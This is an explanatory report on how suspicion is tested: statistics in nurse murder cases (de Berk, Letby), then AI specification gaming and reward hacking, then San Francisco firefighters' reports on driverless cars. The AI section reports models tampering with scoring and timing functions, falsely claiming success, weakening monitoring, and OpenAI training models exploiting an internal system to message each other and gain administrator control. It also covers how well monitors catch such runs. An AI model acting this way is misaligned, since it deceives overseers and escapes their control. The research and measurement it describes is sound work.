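The result depends heavily on the distribution, which the three statisticians assumed rather than fitted to records of individual nurses. They call the variation modest, but it implies a two in three chance that, of two nurses picked at random, one has at least double the other's rate. An earlier draft reached 1 in 9 using revised data, but the statisticians later rejected one of the revisions as making no statistical sense. Green and colleagues say the chance may have been as high as 1 in 25. Nobody knows the right number, but the calculation is no basis for a life sentence if one untested assumption can change its result from one in millions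 to one in dozens.

### Coincidence among many nurses

Even a correct calculation for one nurse can mislead if it ignores how many other nurses there are. Suppose a nurse works a quarter of her ward's shifts, and the ward has five incidents that occur at random. The chance that she is present at all five is 0.25^5, or about 1 in 1,000. Across 500 such wards with 20 such nurses on each, about 10 of the 10,000 nurses will have been present at every incident on their ward by chance alone.

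Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. Anyone who makes enough comparisons will find some extreme results by chance. Colleagues on one of those wards would have difficulty recognising the problem, because they see one nurse and five emergencies, a pattern with only about a 2% chance of occurring on any given ward, without seeing the 490 or so wards where it did not occur. Elffers multiplied by 27 to allow for the other nurses on de Berk's ward, but did not allow for all the other wards where a similar cluster would also have raised an alarm.

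Another error, the prosecutor's fallacy, is to treat the probability of the evidence if the accused is innocent as the probability that she is innocent. Suppose that 10 of 10 million nurses are killers, that every killer produces a striking cluster of deaths, and that an innocent nurse has a one in a million chance of an equally striking one. Then 10 guilty nurses and about 10 innocent ones will have clusters. An expert can truthfully testify that an innocent nurse has only a one in a million chance of such a cluster, even though the accused nurse is about as likely to be innocent as guilty.

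On the same assumptions, if the figure of 1 in 342 million had been correct, de Berk would have been 342 times as likely to be guilty as innocent. With 1 in 49, she is about 20,000 times as likely to be innocent as guilty. Other evidence can change these odds substantially. If falsified records are 100 times as common among killers as among innocent nurses whose shifts coincide with clusters of deaths, finding such records multiplies the odds of guilt by 100.

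In 1988, an American judge refused to convict a nurse on the basis of a cluster alone. Jane Bolding, an intensive care nurse in Maryland, had been the primary nurse for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An epidemiologist testified that the odds against coincidence were about 100 trillion to one. The judge acquitted Bolding, finding that the state had at most placed her at the scene.

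### Choosing the incidents

These calculations all take the list of incidents as given, and in de Berk's case the list was the weakest part. Nobody had defined an incident in advance. Much of the information came from the memories of people who knew that de Berk was under suspicion. The investigators discarded events outside her shifts, relabelled others without clear reasons and moved some to a neighbouring shift. They first attributed one incident to her, then stopped counting it as an incident after it turned out that she had been on holiday at the time.

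If reviewers know which nurse is under suspicion when they decide which events are suspicious, this selection effect can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose a ward has 40 sudden deteriorations, and a nurse who works a quarter of the shifts was present at 10, as expected by chance. Reviewers who don't know who was on duty judge 1 in 5 to be suspicious, which makes 2 of hers and 6 of her colleagues'. Reviewers who know she is the suspect look harder at her cases and give her colleagues the benefit of the doubt, so they mark 5 of hers and 3 of the rest. Both groups find 8 suspicious events, but she was present at 5 of those chosen by the informed reviewers. A nurse with her shifts would be present at 5 or more of 8 events by chance about once in 37 times. If the reviewers then find innocent explanations for the other 3, she was present at all 5 that remain, which would happen by chance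 about once in 1,000 times.

Context can influence even honest reviewers. Green and colleagues describe an experiment by Dror and others in which forensic pathologists judged the same hypothetical autopsy findings. The pathologists were more likely to call a child's death homicide if they read that the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if the child was white and with a grandmother. Some pathologists replied that such information is relevant to the manner of death. Even if it is, a death that a reviewer classed as suspicious because a nurse was present cannot then be used as evidence against that nurse.

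Small omissions could have had a large effect on the figures from the children's hospital, where the list had no incidents in the 887 shifts without de Berk. If staff had forgotten one incident in those shifts, the calculated chance of a coincidence would have been 1 in 1.1 million instead of 1 in 9 million. With four forgotten incidents it would have been 1 in 30,000, and with eight, 1 in 1,900. Elffers also assumed from the start that the ward was having an abnormal number of incidents. There had been none the year before, but even more the year before that, when the ward had a different name. The hospital director, who had renamed the ward, did not tell the investigators this.

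Some of the excess may have been real but had innocent causes. A conscientious nurse checks her patients more often, so she discovers more emergencies on her shifts. De Berk's managers rated her highly and gave her harder work. At about the same time, the hospital began moving babies with genetic defects from intensive care to her medium-care ward, where deaths then rose. At her trial the judges asked her to explain why so many patients had died. She could not, but as an accused nurse she was unlikely to have known about a change in admissions policy.

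### The reopening and the acquittal

The first effective challenge came from Metta de Noo, a doctor and the sister-in-law of the hospital's chief paediatrician. She came to doubt the medical evidence and recruited her brother Ton Derksen, a philosopher of science. Derksen wrote a book with her that set out the flaws in the court's reasoning, and they applied to the Dutch commission that examined possible miscarriages of justice.

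Statisticians helped to rally scientists and the public, but Dutch law required a new fact to reopen the case, and a better calculation from the old data did not qualify. The argument for a retrial therefore centred on the medical evidence, especially the toxicology for the death used to support the rest of the verdict. De Berk left prison in 2008 to await the outcome. A court acquitted her in 2010, after the toxicological evidence had been discredited. The judges praised the nurses, including de Berk, for trying to save patients whose lives had been shortened by doctors' mistakes.

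### Suspicion at the Countess of Chester

The neonatal unit at the Countess of Chester Hospital in northern England usually had no more than two or three deaths a year, according to *Lucy Letby inquiry* (2025), a newspaper account of evidence to the public inquiry under Lady Justice Thirlwall. In June 2015 three babies died there and a fourth barely survived a collapse.

The official monitoring recorded little of this. The hospital kept risk registers at several levels, and any risk that scored above 16 went to senior management, according to counsel in the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Transcript Opening Statements* (2024). Yet nobody entered the rise in deaths until July 2016, and the entry scored the risk to the hospital's reputation higher than the risk to patients, according to Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, a legal briefing. The hospital's board did not routinely receive information about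 neonatal deaths. Staff also left sudden deteriorations out of the incident system and graded deaths too low, according to Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report*.

The consultants made the connection with Letby themselves, by noticing who had been on duty. In late 2015, several clinicians began to suspect deliberate harm. Mondaq's *Learnings For Local Government From The Thirlwall Inquiry* reports that people who heard their concerns repeatedly replied that there was "no evidence", and that Letby's working pattern or her allocation to sicker babies could explain the association. Both explanations were possible, as they had been for de Berk, but they were untested, and the people who offered them used them as a reason to wait when they should have investigated.

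In July 2016 the hospital moved Letby off the unit, then brought in the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health for an external review. The reviewers recorded that the consultants based their allegation on Letby's presence each time a baby died and on a "gut feeling", as *Private Eye* reported. They also heard that she was a capable nurse whose nursing colleagues thought highly of her, which managers later raised in their own defence. The Thirlwall Inquiry concluded that neither the internal nor the external reviews properly addressed deliberate harm, and that the consultants were themselves investigated, according to Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report Published* (2026). The hospital did not contact the police until May 2017.

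The hospital had held a different kind of evidence since August 2015, when a blood test on a boy known as Baby F produced an abnormal insulin result. The body releases a substance called C-peptide along with its own insulin, so a high insulin level with little C-peptide suggests that someone has given the patient insulin. Doctors noted the result and took no action. In the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Written Closing Submission of Family Group 2 and 3* (2025), lawyers for bereaved families call this the clearest opportunity to stop Letby. They point out that similar results at a hospital in Grantham in 1991 had ended the crimes of Beverley Allitt, another nurse who murdered children. On the families' account, the official laboratory result was stronger evidence than the consultants' tally, and nobody connected the two.

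### The convictions and the challenge to them

In 2023 a jury convicted Letby of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder six others. A second jury convicted her of another attempted murder in 2024. The prosecution said she had injected babies with air, poisoned them with insulin or force-fed them milk. Its evidence included the insulin test results, the opinions of medical experts and a note from her home with the words "I am evil I did this". Her barrister said the note expressed anguish and was not a confession. Prosecutors had similarly relied on de Berk's diary, which mentioned a "compulsion" and "a very great secret".

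The prosecution also showed the first jury a chart of 25 deaths and collapses, with Letby the only nurse on duty for every one. The chart left out other deaths on the unit in the same period. Such a chart is strong evidence only if the people who chose the events did so without regard to who was on duty. According to the prosecution, medical evidence, not the rota, showed that those events were attacks. The prosecution needed both kinds of evidence, because a blood test can suggest that somebody gave a baby insulin but cannot identify the person, while a rota shows who was present but not whether anyone did harm.

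In 2024 a group of 24 statisticians and medical specialists asked the Thirlwall Inquiry to consider whether something other than a malicious nurse could explain the deaths, but the inquiry refused. According to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2024), the inquiry's chair and leading counsel treated the concerns as coming from people who had not attended the trials. The article objects that the group also included authorities on newborn medicine and epidemiology. Their expertise is relevant, but jurors heard months of medical evidence that a critic of the chart may not have studied.

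An international panel of doctors has made the more far-reaching challenge, arguing that natural causes and poor care explain the deaths and collapses. Phil Hammond, the doctor who had written about Bristol for *Private Eye*, questions the diagnosis of injected air. In *The Lessons of the Lucy Letby Case*, he asks how seven experienced consultants could have missed several such deaths when the prosecution's lead expert, who had not practised since 2009, found them so quickly. The consultants may have missed them because doctors seldom look for a cause they cannot imagine. Hammond's question is a reason to re-examine the diagnosis, but it does not show that the diagnosis was wrong. Lawyers for a group of bereaved parents say the panel's summary reports contain serious errors, as *Private Eye* has also reported. Press conferences and lawyers' letters cannot settle this dispute, but an appeal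 court could hear both sides' experts under cross-examination.

Letby has not had such a hearing. Judges twice refused her permission to appeal in 2024 (Henrys, *CPS decision not to charge Lucy Letby over six more babies upheld*, 2026). In February 2025 she applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which can send a case back to the appeal court if it sees a real possibility that the conviction would not be upheld. The commission received the main submissions that May but did not get the defence files until December (The Justice Gap, *CCRC publishes timeline for Letby application*, 2026). Her barrister says the commission now has 31 reports by 26 experts.

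In November 2026 Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review. They allege that clinical safety concerns involving Peter Hindmarsh, a prosecution expert who gave evidence about insulin, were not disclosed, according to IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026). The commission had not yet announced a decision. In January 2026 prosecutors declined to charge her over nine more children because they found the evidence insufficient, although the police had believed it met the standard. An independent prosecutor upheld that decision for the six cases that families asked to have reviewed. Neither the request for a review nor the decision on charges changes her existing convictions.

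The Thirlwall Inquiry published its report on 15 September 2026. It did not examine whether Letby was guilty. The Straits Times' *Some of British nurse Lucy Letby’s baby murders could have been avoided* reports that the inquiry found "a complete failure" to protect babies and concluded that earlier action could have prevented at least two of the murders. Letby's barrister replied that the inquiry had started from the wrong premise. Police arrested three former senior managers in 2025 on suspicion of gross negligence manslaughter, and that investigation continues.

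### Acting on suspicion and testing it

The Thirlwall Inquiry's main criticism was that staff and managers thought they needed proof before they could act. Its *Chapter 45* recommends that every NHS hospital have a one-page protocol by 31 March 2027. Under the protocol, managers must act immediately when someone raises a suspicion of deliberate harm in good faith, even if they don't believe it or the person raising it is unsure. The first step will probably be to move the suspected member of staff. Managers may do nothing only if the concern is obviously irrational or malicious, and they must record why they think so.

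Harold Shipman's case shows the danger of a higher threshold. Other doctors noticed that unusually many of his patients were dying and raised the alarm. Police investigated in 1998 but found too little evidence to charge him, and he remained in practice. A different kind of evidence later proved his colleagues right: altered wills, lethal doses of sedatives, and medical records he had falsified to make healthy patients look ill.

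Managers can also take that lesson too far. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado suggest that fear of missing another Shipman influenced the case of Ben Geen, an English nurse who received a life sentence for two murders and for seriously harming 15 other patients. Gill believes Geen is innocent, but the convictions stand. Hospitals that follow the protocol will sometimes remove innocent nurses from their wards, which seriously harms them. The protocol is still the better policy, provided that nobody treats removal as a finding of guilt, because a hospital can reverse a removal, unlike a patient's death.

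In the RSS guidance, Green and colleagues advise investigators to consult a panel of experts independent of both the suspect and the hospital, since managers may find it easier to believe in one bad nurse than in the effects of their own staffing decisions. The panel should list every plausible cause, including changes in patients, staffing, equipment or transfer policy. When babies died in a Toronto hospital, suspicion fell on a nurse, and it was discovered only later that latex in feeding tubes and bottles could have been responsible. Investigators should also consult professional statisticians, who should report the size of any effect as well as its p-value and explain what the p-value does not mean. Finally, investigators should look for evidence that does not depend on the count. If they search properly where such evidence ought to exist and find none, they should treat its absence as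 evidence in the suspect's favour.

The central recommendation is blind classification, with a lead investigator who knows the whole case and specialists who do not. In a hospital inquiry it could work like this:

1. The lead investigator fixes the period and the definition of an event, and collects every death and collapse that fits, whoever was on duty.
2. Someone removes staff names and shift details from the records.
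3. Outside specialists judge each event and write down their conclusions. Toxicologists test samples without knowing whether the suspect had access to the patient.
4. Only then does the lead investigator compare the results with the rota.

American forensic pathologists have strongly opposed blinding in their routine work because, they argue, any detail of a case may be medically relevant. Green and colleagues would still not tell them whether the suspect had access to the patient, at least until they have recorded their conclusions. The court will consider the suspect's presence separately, so the same fact counts twice if the pathologist has already taken it into account. Blinding cannot restore events that staff never recorded, and it may not work for doctors from the same unit, who will often remember who was there.

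If deaths stop after a suspected nurse is moved, the reason may also be something else that changed at the same time. Colleagues will naturally see the change as confirmation, as investigators did when cardiac arrests fell after Bolding left her unit. The Chester unit gave up its level 2 neonatal status in July 2016, the month Letby left, according to the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Written Closing Submission of Countess of Chester Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2025). A lower-level unit cares for less fragile babies, so deaths would probably have fallen whether or not anyone had been harming them.

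## Researchers' lists of AI systems that exploit flawed goals

Colleagues at Bristol and Chester became suspicious because too many patients were dying, but AI researchers sometimes have to be suspicious of good results. An AI system can score well on its stated goal while defeating the goal's purpose. This is called specification gaming, or reward hacking, a name that comes from the reward used in reinforcement learning. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a student who gets a good mark by copying someone else's homework, without learning anything.

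Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, software calculates a reward, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Designers decide what earns a reward and often settle for something easy to count.

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect racing ability and included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent steered its boat into a lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent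 scored 20% higher on average than human players.

As an invented example, suppose a full race takes 100 seconds and passes 25 targets worth one point each. A boat that circles every 10 seconds and hits three targets each time scores 30 points in those 100 seconds, 20% more than a boat that hits every target on the course.

The score is a reasonable proxy for racing ability in people, who generally want to win the race as well as collect points, but the agent's training rewarded only the points. Anyone who saw only the benchmark results would have ranked the agent above the human players, because the problem was visible only to someone watching the boat. Krakovna and colleagues add that a weaker learning algorithm might never have found such a trick, so a better algorithm can produce a worse result.

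### From laboratory stories to public lists

Researchers had been telling each other such stories for decades. Many came from digital evolution, in which a computer copies programs or simulated creatures with small random changes and lets the best ones reproduce. A formula called a fitness function usually determines which are best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains why few of the stories reached print. Researchers usually treated the odd behaviour as a bug, fixed it and started again. They then published the experiment that worked and mentioned the earlier one as a joke in a conference talk.

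Lehman and colleagues sent a request to the field's mailing lists to collect the stories before people forgot them. They received 90 submissions, chose 32 and made the contributors co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand. Some describe solutions that were better than expected or behaviour that resembled something in nature, rather than failures.

In one case, Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jump, scoring each by how high its centre of gravity rose. Some creatures evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height of whichever block had started closest to the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air. They scored almost ten times better than before without jumping.

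GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution, had to fix a sorting program whose tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the sorting program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and then it and all its competitors received perfect scores.

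Charles Ofria's case is the most worrying for anyone who relies on tests. He wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed those that outpaced their parents. Reproduction rates rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. Ofria then made the test inputs as random as the normal ones, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that speed up reproduction, so some of them passed. He solved the problem only by tracking reproduction rates in the main population.

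Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, published a broader list in April 2018. She merged several existing collections, including Lehman's, into a public spreadsheet of 30 cases and added a form so anyone could submit more. She checked whether each submission was specification gaming or merely surprising. She had spent about ten hours on the list by the time it had 50 entries, and it had around 60 by April 2020.

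### What the lists can prove

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. The lists also show that it happens with very different methods and tasks, which makes it hard to blame a single careless laboratory. Krakovna found the lists useful for answering the common objection that designers can simply close the loophole. Each loophole looks obvious afterwards, but 50 different ones suggest that designers will keep missing some. Krcah's second attempt also shows that fixing one loophole can create another.

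The lists can't show how often any of this happens, because nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. Krakovna's list doubled in two years, but this doesn't mean that gaming became more common, since contributors could send in old cases as well as new ones. Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between the intended goal and the fitness function is probably the most common surprise in their field, but this is an informed impression and they did not count cases. Researchers also can't estimate the total from the overlap between the two lists, because part of the overlap comes from Krakovna copying cases from Lehman's.

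Lehman and colleagues call their selection a "greatest hits" collection, and people are more likely to remember and submit an amusing story than a dull one. The lists are probably skewed more by a less obvious effect, researchers' tendency to investigate results that look absurd or too good to be true. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected slow progress, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, so he examined the simulator. The software was applying so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as a perfectly gentle landing. If the same error had improved the score by only 5%, Feldt would have had much less reason to look. The lists therefore probably omit modest exploits, which are the most likely to survive into published results.

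### The network that detected the weather

The best-known story of this kind probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army wanted a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to find tanks in photographs. The network did very well until someone tried it on new pictures. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the ones without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

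Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, spent more than five years looking for the original source of the tank story. Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which differ in almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. The photographs differ in cloud cover, the angle of the shadows or the way someone developed the film. The researchers discover their mistake within hours, or during a demonstration to military officers. One man recalled that the version he heard in 1984 was about pigeons. Writers who give a source cite another recent retelling, often one by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but he left the word out of his book of the same year.

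The tank story most likely began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 he recalled a talk he had heard about 50 years earlier on a network that detected tanks, where he suggested that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern thinks people repeated this suggestion until they were telling it as a finding. An Army project in the early 1960s did search for tanks in aerial photographs, and its researchers were already processing the images to remove differences in brightness. They said the method worked well, but the Army classified their final reports, so they could not publish the results.

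Gwern's reconstruction is partly guesswork, because it depends on one man's memory after half a century and nobody has established that Fredkin's talk was about that project. A failed search can't prove that no such network existed. But after so many people have looked, those who present the story as fact need to produce a source.

Documented cases can also change in the retelling. Gwern found a 2017 article about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The article presented this as an accident, but the researchers had trained the network that way on purpose, to test whether people would notice. The boat story has also changed slightly. Krakovna and colleagues describe its points as a "shaping reward", meaning a reward given along the way to make a goal easier to learn, but OpenAI's account shows that they were the game's ordinary score. Readers can correct this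 because OpenAI's account is public.

The tank story describes a real problem, which helps explain why it lasts. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites a 2018 study of models meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models had learned to recognise scans from hospitals with more pneumonia, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Gwern recommends telling true stories like this one instead of the tank story, and many entries in Krakovna's list came from the collection in Gwern's essay.

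### Counting reward hacking

Evaluators began to measure reward hacking in leading language models in 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined OpenAI's o3 before its release that April. OpenAI summarised the results in o3's system card, a document that reports a model's safety tests. METR detected reward hacking in about 1% of all task attempts, but the rate was much higher on one task, which asked o3 to speed up an operation on a graphics chip. The model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs (21%), for example by changing the timing functions so that they recorded a tiny running time. With only 24 runs, the true rate for the task could plausibly be from 9% to 40%.

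In October 2025, METR (2025) released MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts in which 21 models worked on 403 tasks. It includes 103 confirmed cases in which a model ignored or bypassed a task's constraints without being prompted to. These cases make up 0.9% of the transcripts, close to the figure for o3, but METR warns against treating such frequencies as base rates. Its staff found the cases by searching for anomalous scores and for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and the set also contains about 1,500 runs in which staff told the model to misbehave. Another 8,229 transcripts are only presumed harmless. METR expects about 6% of these labels, or roughly 490, to be wrong, though the errors may not all involve reward hacking.

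METR built MALT to test monitors, which are AI models that read transcripts and flag suspicious ones. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. If 10 runs in 1,000 involve reward hacking, such a monitor catches 8 or 9 of them and also flags about 50 harmless runs. A person still has to read all the flagged runs to tell them apart.

By 2026 models were reward hacking often enough to make measurements of their abilities unreliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. For GPT-5.6 Sol this was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success,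 according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR considers its test reliable. METR's account is also not fully independent, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it.

Other tests make exploits easier to recognise. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and uses two AI judges to decide whether an agent's improvement is genuine. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds in exploits that ordinary software can detect with certainty. Anthropic gives its models coding problems that have no honest solution, and *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the results. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that can use software tools.

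| Test | Models | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, all task attempts | o3 | about 1% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Range across models | 0% to 13.9% |
| *BAITBENCH*, planted shortcuts | Range across seven agents | 20.8% to 76.1% |
| Anthropic's impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | Claude Mythos Preview | 20.0% |

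These rates depend on the test as much as on the model. Two Claude models had a rate of 0% on Thaman's benchmark, while Claude agents had the two highest rates on *BAITBENCH*. The rates also depend on which runs are counted. A Kimi agent had the lowest rate on *BAITBENCH* at 20.8%, but its rate was 46.8% among the runs classed as "engaged". An impossible problem shows what a model does when it has no honest way to succeed, a situation that may be rare in ordinary work.

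Still, researchers can use the tests to answer questions that they can't answer with a list of anecdotes, such as whether it helps to tell a model not to cheat. This instruction nearly halved Claude Mythos Preview's hacking rate on the impossible coding problems, but on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer, the older Claude Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). Researchers can also test whether more capable models hack more. Rogero reports that two studies found they generally do, with exceptions for one company's models in each, and that a third found the opposite.

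The research group Transluce examined real coding sessions, rather than prepared tests, for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. According to Rogero, nearly 2% of the transcripts contained a severe case. This figure is closer to what the old lists left unknown, though it covers only coding and the behaviour Transluce looked for.

### What testers still find by chance

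Planting a shortcut in a test shows how often agents use an exploit that the designer has already thought of, but someone has to notice other exploits before they can be measured. In late 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, described how users of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of bug-fixing, discovered that agents were searching a project's stored history for information about its future code. Evaluators could then look for this trick, but earlier scores may include results obtained this way. A reward can also encourage a habit that no test covers, as when OpenAI's scoring for a "nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins.

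Rogero describes a much more serious case from 2026. For over two months, models that OpenAI was training exploited an internal software management system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

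## San Francisco firefighters' reports on driverless cars

In 2022 and 2023, regulators of driverless cars relied on collision reports, because companies had to report few other mishaps. Meanwhile, San Francisco's firefighters were encountering cars that hit nobody but stopped in front of fire engines, entered fire scenes or blocked station doors. They recorded these encounters on a fire department form. The reports were ordinary paperwork within the department, but no regulator had asked for them, so they were an unofficial record of driverless cars.

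The cars belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, a sister company of Google. In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services, allowed Cruise to charge for rides in 30 driverless cars, at night and in part of the city. That December Cruise applied to operate throughout San Francisco at all hours, starting with 100 cars and adding more at its own discretion. The city's transport agency, the SFMTA, objected in its *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023). Waymo was also seeking a permit.

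### What companies had to report

Companies answered to three regulators. SFCTA's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025), by the county's transport planners, describes the regulators' rules. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked companies to report collisions that caused damage, injury or death, but not unplanned stops, traffic violations, obstructed emergency crews or miles driven.

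California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may use public roads. For cars being tested, it collected yearly figures on collisions, miles and disengagements, which occur when automated driving ends and a person takes over. A company with a permit for commercial service did not have to report any data to the DMV. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) required quarterly reports on commercial trips, including collisions, citations and complaints, but not on cars that stopped and blocked a lane.

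Rules that require operators to report only collisions can miss even an injury. The SFMTA gave the example of a driverless car that stops in a bicycle lane to pick up a passenger. A cyclist swerves around it and another car hits her. The driverless car didn't touch anyone, so its operator has no collision to report. An operator also has no collision to report when a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child.

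Cruise and Waymo also asked the CPUC to keep much of their data confidential. Cruise blacked out the mileage of its commercial service, so outsiders could not calculate a rate from a count of incidents. At a CPUC workshop in June 2023, Friedlander argued on the city's behalf that the existing requirements could not show the number, rate or impact of the new hazards (*San Francisco Near Term Priority Metrics & Data Uses*, 2023).

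### From "Unusual Occurrence" to "Autonomous Vehicle Incident"

Firefighters already had a general form, the Unusual Occurrence report, for telling their superiors about unusual events. From about April 2022, the department told them to file one whenever a driverless car changed what they would normally have done or did something they thought dangerous. Darius Luttropp, the deputy chief in charge of operations, explained the system in a sworn statement attached to SFMTA's *San Francisco's Motion to Stay Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded* (2023). Only firefighters could file the reports. They usually did so after the emergency was over, and each report then went up the chain of command.

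The earliest report attached to the motion describes a night in April 2022. Engine 12 was on its way to a fire with its siren on when it came up behind a stopped garbage truck. The crew would normally have driven round it, but a driverless Cruise car came from the other direction and stopped beside the truck. The engine could not move until the garbage truck's driver ran back and drove off. A superior added that such cars were "becoming a nuisance".

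A typical entry has a few numbered sentences that give the time, the place, the emergency call, what the car did and how the crew got past it. Many describe short delays on calls that turned out to be minor. Others are more alarming:

- In March 2023, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape after a storm and caught a fallen overhead wire on their roofs. The power was off.
- In June, a Waymo car blocked Engine 2 in its station during a medical call. It took more than eight minutes to get the car into manual mode so that someone could move it.
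- In July, a Cruise car occupied the space that Truck 5 needed for its ladder at a burning apartment building. The crew waited 30 seconds, then parked on the far side of the street and worked without the ladder.

Some entries are weak evidence against driverless cars. In one, a person in the Cruise car's driver's seat waved and smiled but did not move the car. In another, a reversing fire engine hit a parked car after a Cruise car distracted the firefighter guiding the engine. In a third, a fire truck could not fit between two Cruise cars on one side of the street and double-parked cars on the other, so human drivers shared the blame. The department had no equivalent form for people who double-park, so the reports cannot show whether driverless cars delayed fire engines more often than human drivers did. Luttropp replied that human drivers nearly always move when a firefighter tells them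 to.

On 5 June 2023 the department replaced the general form with one called "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". Luttropp said it did so because there were so many of these events and it wanted simpler reporting. The new form had separate boxes for the company, the number of cars, the licence plate and the time the company took to respond. Crews often left some boxes blank, since a driver on the way to a fire has no time to note a licence plate. The change also caused some double counting. An officer who had described the reversing accident on the old form had to submit it again on the new one, and the city gave both versions to the CPUC.

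### Three counts

Public debate often ran together three figures that covered different things:

| Count | Period | What it covers | Where the entries came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 29 May to 31 December 2022 | Unplanned stops that blocked traffic lanes | Mainly calls to 911, the emergency number |
| 55 | April 2022 to 8 August 2023 | Interference with firefighters | Fire crews' written reports |
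| Almost 600 | Start of driverless service to early August 2023 | Unplanned stops and erratic driving of all kinds | 911 calls, city staff, news reports and social media |

The first count began when managers at the city's emergency department noticed several 911 calls about driverless cars stopped in the road. Most of the 92 stops involved Cruise cars. In 15% of cases, several Cruise cars stopped together, as on Mission Street in September 2022, when five of them held up a bus with 45 passengers for at least 13 minutes.

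The SFMTA stressed that 88% of the stops were on streets with public transport and 70% on the streets with the most serious crashes. Some of that concentration is probably because more people see a car that stops on a busy street. The agency itself argued that it must be missing many stops because the cars ran mostly at night, when few people were around to see them.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, obtained about 15 of the fire department's reports in spring 2023 (Mission Local, 2023) and published 55 just before the CPUC's vote in August (Mission Local, 2023). The city's motion, filed six days after the vote, attached nearly 60. At least four events appear twice in that set, which leaves about 55 separate incidents. Roughly a third of them involved Waymo.

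With each event counted once, crews reported about 1.6 incidents a week in March and April 2023 and about 2.5 a week from May to 10 August. The companies were putting more cars on the road, which may explain some of the rise. But in late April a senior officer wrote on one report that many incidents were going unreported, and told battalion chiefs to make sure crews filed reports, so the rise is partly an increase in reporting.

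The largest figure comes from a CPUC hearing on 7 August about driverless cars and emergency crews. Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), in *CPUC Status Conference*, put the total at almost 600 incidents and called this "likely a fraction" of the true number. SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023) lists reports by city staff among the sources of the city's 2023 figures. The wider count therefore probably includes many of the firefighters' reports, and adding the three figures together would probably count some incidents more than once.

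The city had good reasons to think its count was low. Witnesses do not always call 911, busy firefighters skip paperwork, and the companies did not disclose how often their cars stopped. Cruise told the hearing that its staff had gone out to fetch a car in 177 "vehicle retrieval events", which took an average of 14 minutes each to resolve. These were only some of the stops, and Cruise did not say when it started timing them. If it had given the city a full list of stops with times and places, the two sides could have matched their records and estimated how many stops both had missed.

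Nobody publicly checked the firefighters' reports against the cars' own data, but other evidence supports them. In February 2023, a police officer's body camera recorded a Waymo car creeping towards a fire hose while he shouted at it to stay. According to Nicholson and colleagues, both companies also conceded that their remote staff had made errors when they reviewed a sample of incidents with the city.

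### The dispute before the vote

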